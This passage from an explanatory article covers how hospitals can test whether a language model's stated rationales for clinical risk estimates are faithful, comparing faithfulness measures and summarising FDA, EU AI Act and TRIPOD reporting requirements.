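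Some failures should count against a model whatever its average score. The rubric review recommends capping the total score when a response omits a safety-critical item, so that good marks elsewhere can't make up for the omission. It cites a study of five difficult scenarios written by clinicians, in which leading language models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of the most critical ones. By the same logic, a hospital could reject any system whose rationales leave out an influence large enough to change a treatment decision, even in only one cue test.

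### Objections to the tests

Nobody can check a rationale against a list of the language model's true reasons for its estimate, because no such list exists. The tests show how the output responds to changes in the input, and different internal processes could produce the same responses. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) goes further by intervening inside the network. It runs a second version of a problem in which one reasoning step names something different, leading to a different final answer, and copies the network's activity at that step into the original run. If the answer changes to exactly the one that follows from the altered step, the model was using that step. Any other change might only mean that the intervention disturbed the computation. The paper concludes that the usual method, editing the text, overstates faithfulness.

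This kind of experiment requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital using a commercial product won't have. Testing the model's behaviour may be enough for deciding when to override an estimate. If the rationale attributes a high estimate to creatinine, and correcting the creatinine value lowers the estimate as expected, the doctor makes the right decision regardless of how the network produced the estimate. The hospital can also test the protocol by running it on a regression, once with the regression's true contributions and once with false ones. The protocol should accept the true explanations and reject nearly all the false ones.

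Measures of faithfulness also disagree with one another. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two of them to four models' explanations for common-sense questions. On average, the measures gave opposite results for 48% of the explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three well-known measures can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful. Two of these are sufficiency, which is how far the model's output falls when only the stated factors remain, and comprehensiveness, which is how far it falls when they are removed. A faithful explanation should score low on sufficiency and high on comprehensiveness.

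For example, suppose a patient with raised creatinine and raised cystatin C is having emergency surgery, and the model puts his risk at 40%. The model treats the two blood tests as interchangeable, so either alone is enough to indicate poor kidney function.

| Stated reason | Estimate with only this factor in the record | Estimate with only this factor removed |
|---|---|---|
| Raised creatinine | 30% | 40% |
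| Emergency surgery | 15% | 30% |

Creatinine is the better explanation by sufficiency, because the estimate falls by 10 points when only creatinine is kept and by 25 points when only emergency surgery is kept. Emergency surgery is better by comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the estimate by 10 points, while removing creatinine changes nothing as long as cystatin C remains.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither measure is correct in general, because "faithful" doesn't specify which comparisons matter. The choice must depend on what people will use the explanation for. They study the notices in which US lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. They examine one bank's method for choosing those reasons and find that the legal setting justifies some of its choices but leaves others open. A doctor who suspects a laboratory error wants to know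 how the estimate would change if one entry were different, which favours effective weights, which resemble comprehensiveness. A doctor who wants to know whether kidney disease alone would put a patient at high risk would need something closer to sufficiency. A hospital should choose its main measure before it sees any results, or it may report whichever one the model passes.

Editing a single factor can also produce an unrealistic patient, which is one reason to compare pairs of real patients as well. If a factor changes the model's estimate when analysts edit it but not when it differs between real patients, they should check whether the edited records are realistic before concluding that the rationale is wrong.

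### What regulators and reporting guidelines require

The FDA's January 2026 guidance covers four criteria for exempting decision-support software from US device rules. For the fourth, the independent review described earlier, the FDA recommends that developers describe the intended users and patients, the required inputs, how they built and validated the algorithm, and the data they used. The software should also show relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected values.

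A published regression can meet most of these recommendations with its formula and a validation study. A language model's developer can describe its training and validation in general terms, but would have to rely on the rationale for much of the explanation of how the model's logic applied to a particular patient. The FDA doesn't ask for evidence that such an explanation is faithful to how the model reached its estimate. It notes that some developers may need usability testing, but that would only show whether clinicians understand the explanation.

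According to the guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that predicts future cardiovascular events from blood pressure, smoking, weight and a blood test, provided the software meets the other criteria. If the same software predicted an event within the next 24 hours, it would remain a regulated device. Likewise, the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days or a year after a lung transplant for use in planning, but software that predicts death in hospital from nearly live measurements to trigger immediate action would remain regulated.

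The distinction depends partly on how much time clinicians have. The FDA considers clinicians who must act urgently unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation and more prone to automation bias. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026), the 2026 version moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth but still didn't define when a decision is time-critical. A model that estimates kidney injury within seven days of surgery could fall on either side, depending on whether doctors use it to plan care or to respond to an alarm. Covington also says the guidance doesn't address AI, although the FDA does mention AI techniques among the methods a developer may need to describe.

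The European Union's AI Act sets stricter duties for high-risk systems, which can include medical software. Developers will have to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output, and design them so that people can oversee them and stay alert to automation bias. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Act doesn't specify a test of whether stated reasons are faithful, so much will depend on the technical standards and on how regulators read "interpret".

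Reporting guidelines cover more of the protocol, but they specify what researchers should publish, not what a model must achieve. TRIPOD+AI (2024), a 27-item checklist for studies of clinical prediction models, calls for enough detail about the model for others to use and evaluate it, and for performance results with confidence intervals, including results for important patient groups. TRIPOD-LLM (2025) extends the approach to language models and adds items on the model version, prompts and settings. Together they cover the fixed version, the accuracy checks and the results by group, but neither, as first published, requires researchers to test whether a model's stated reasons affected its estimates.
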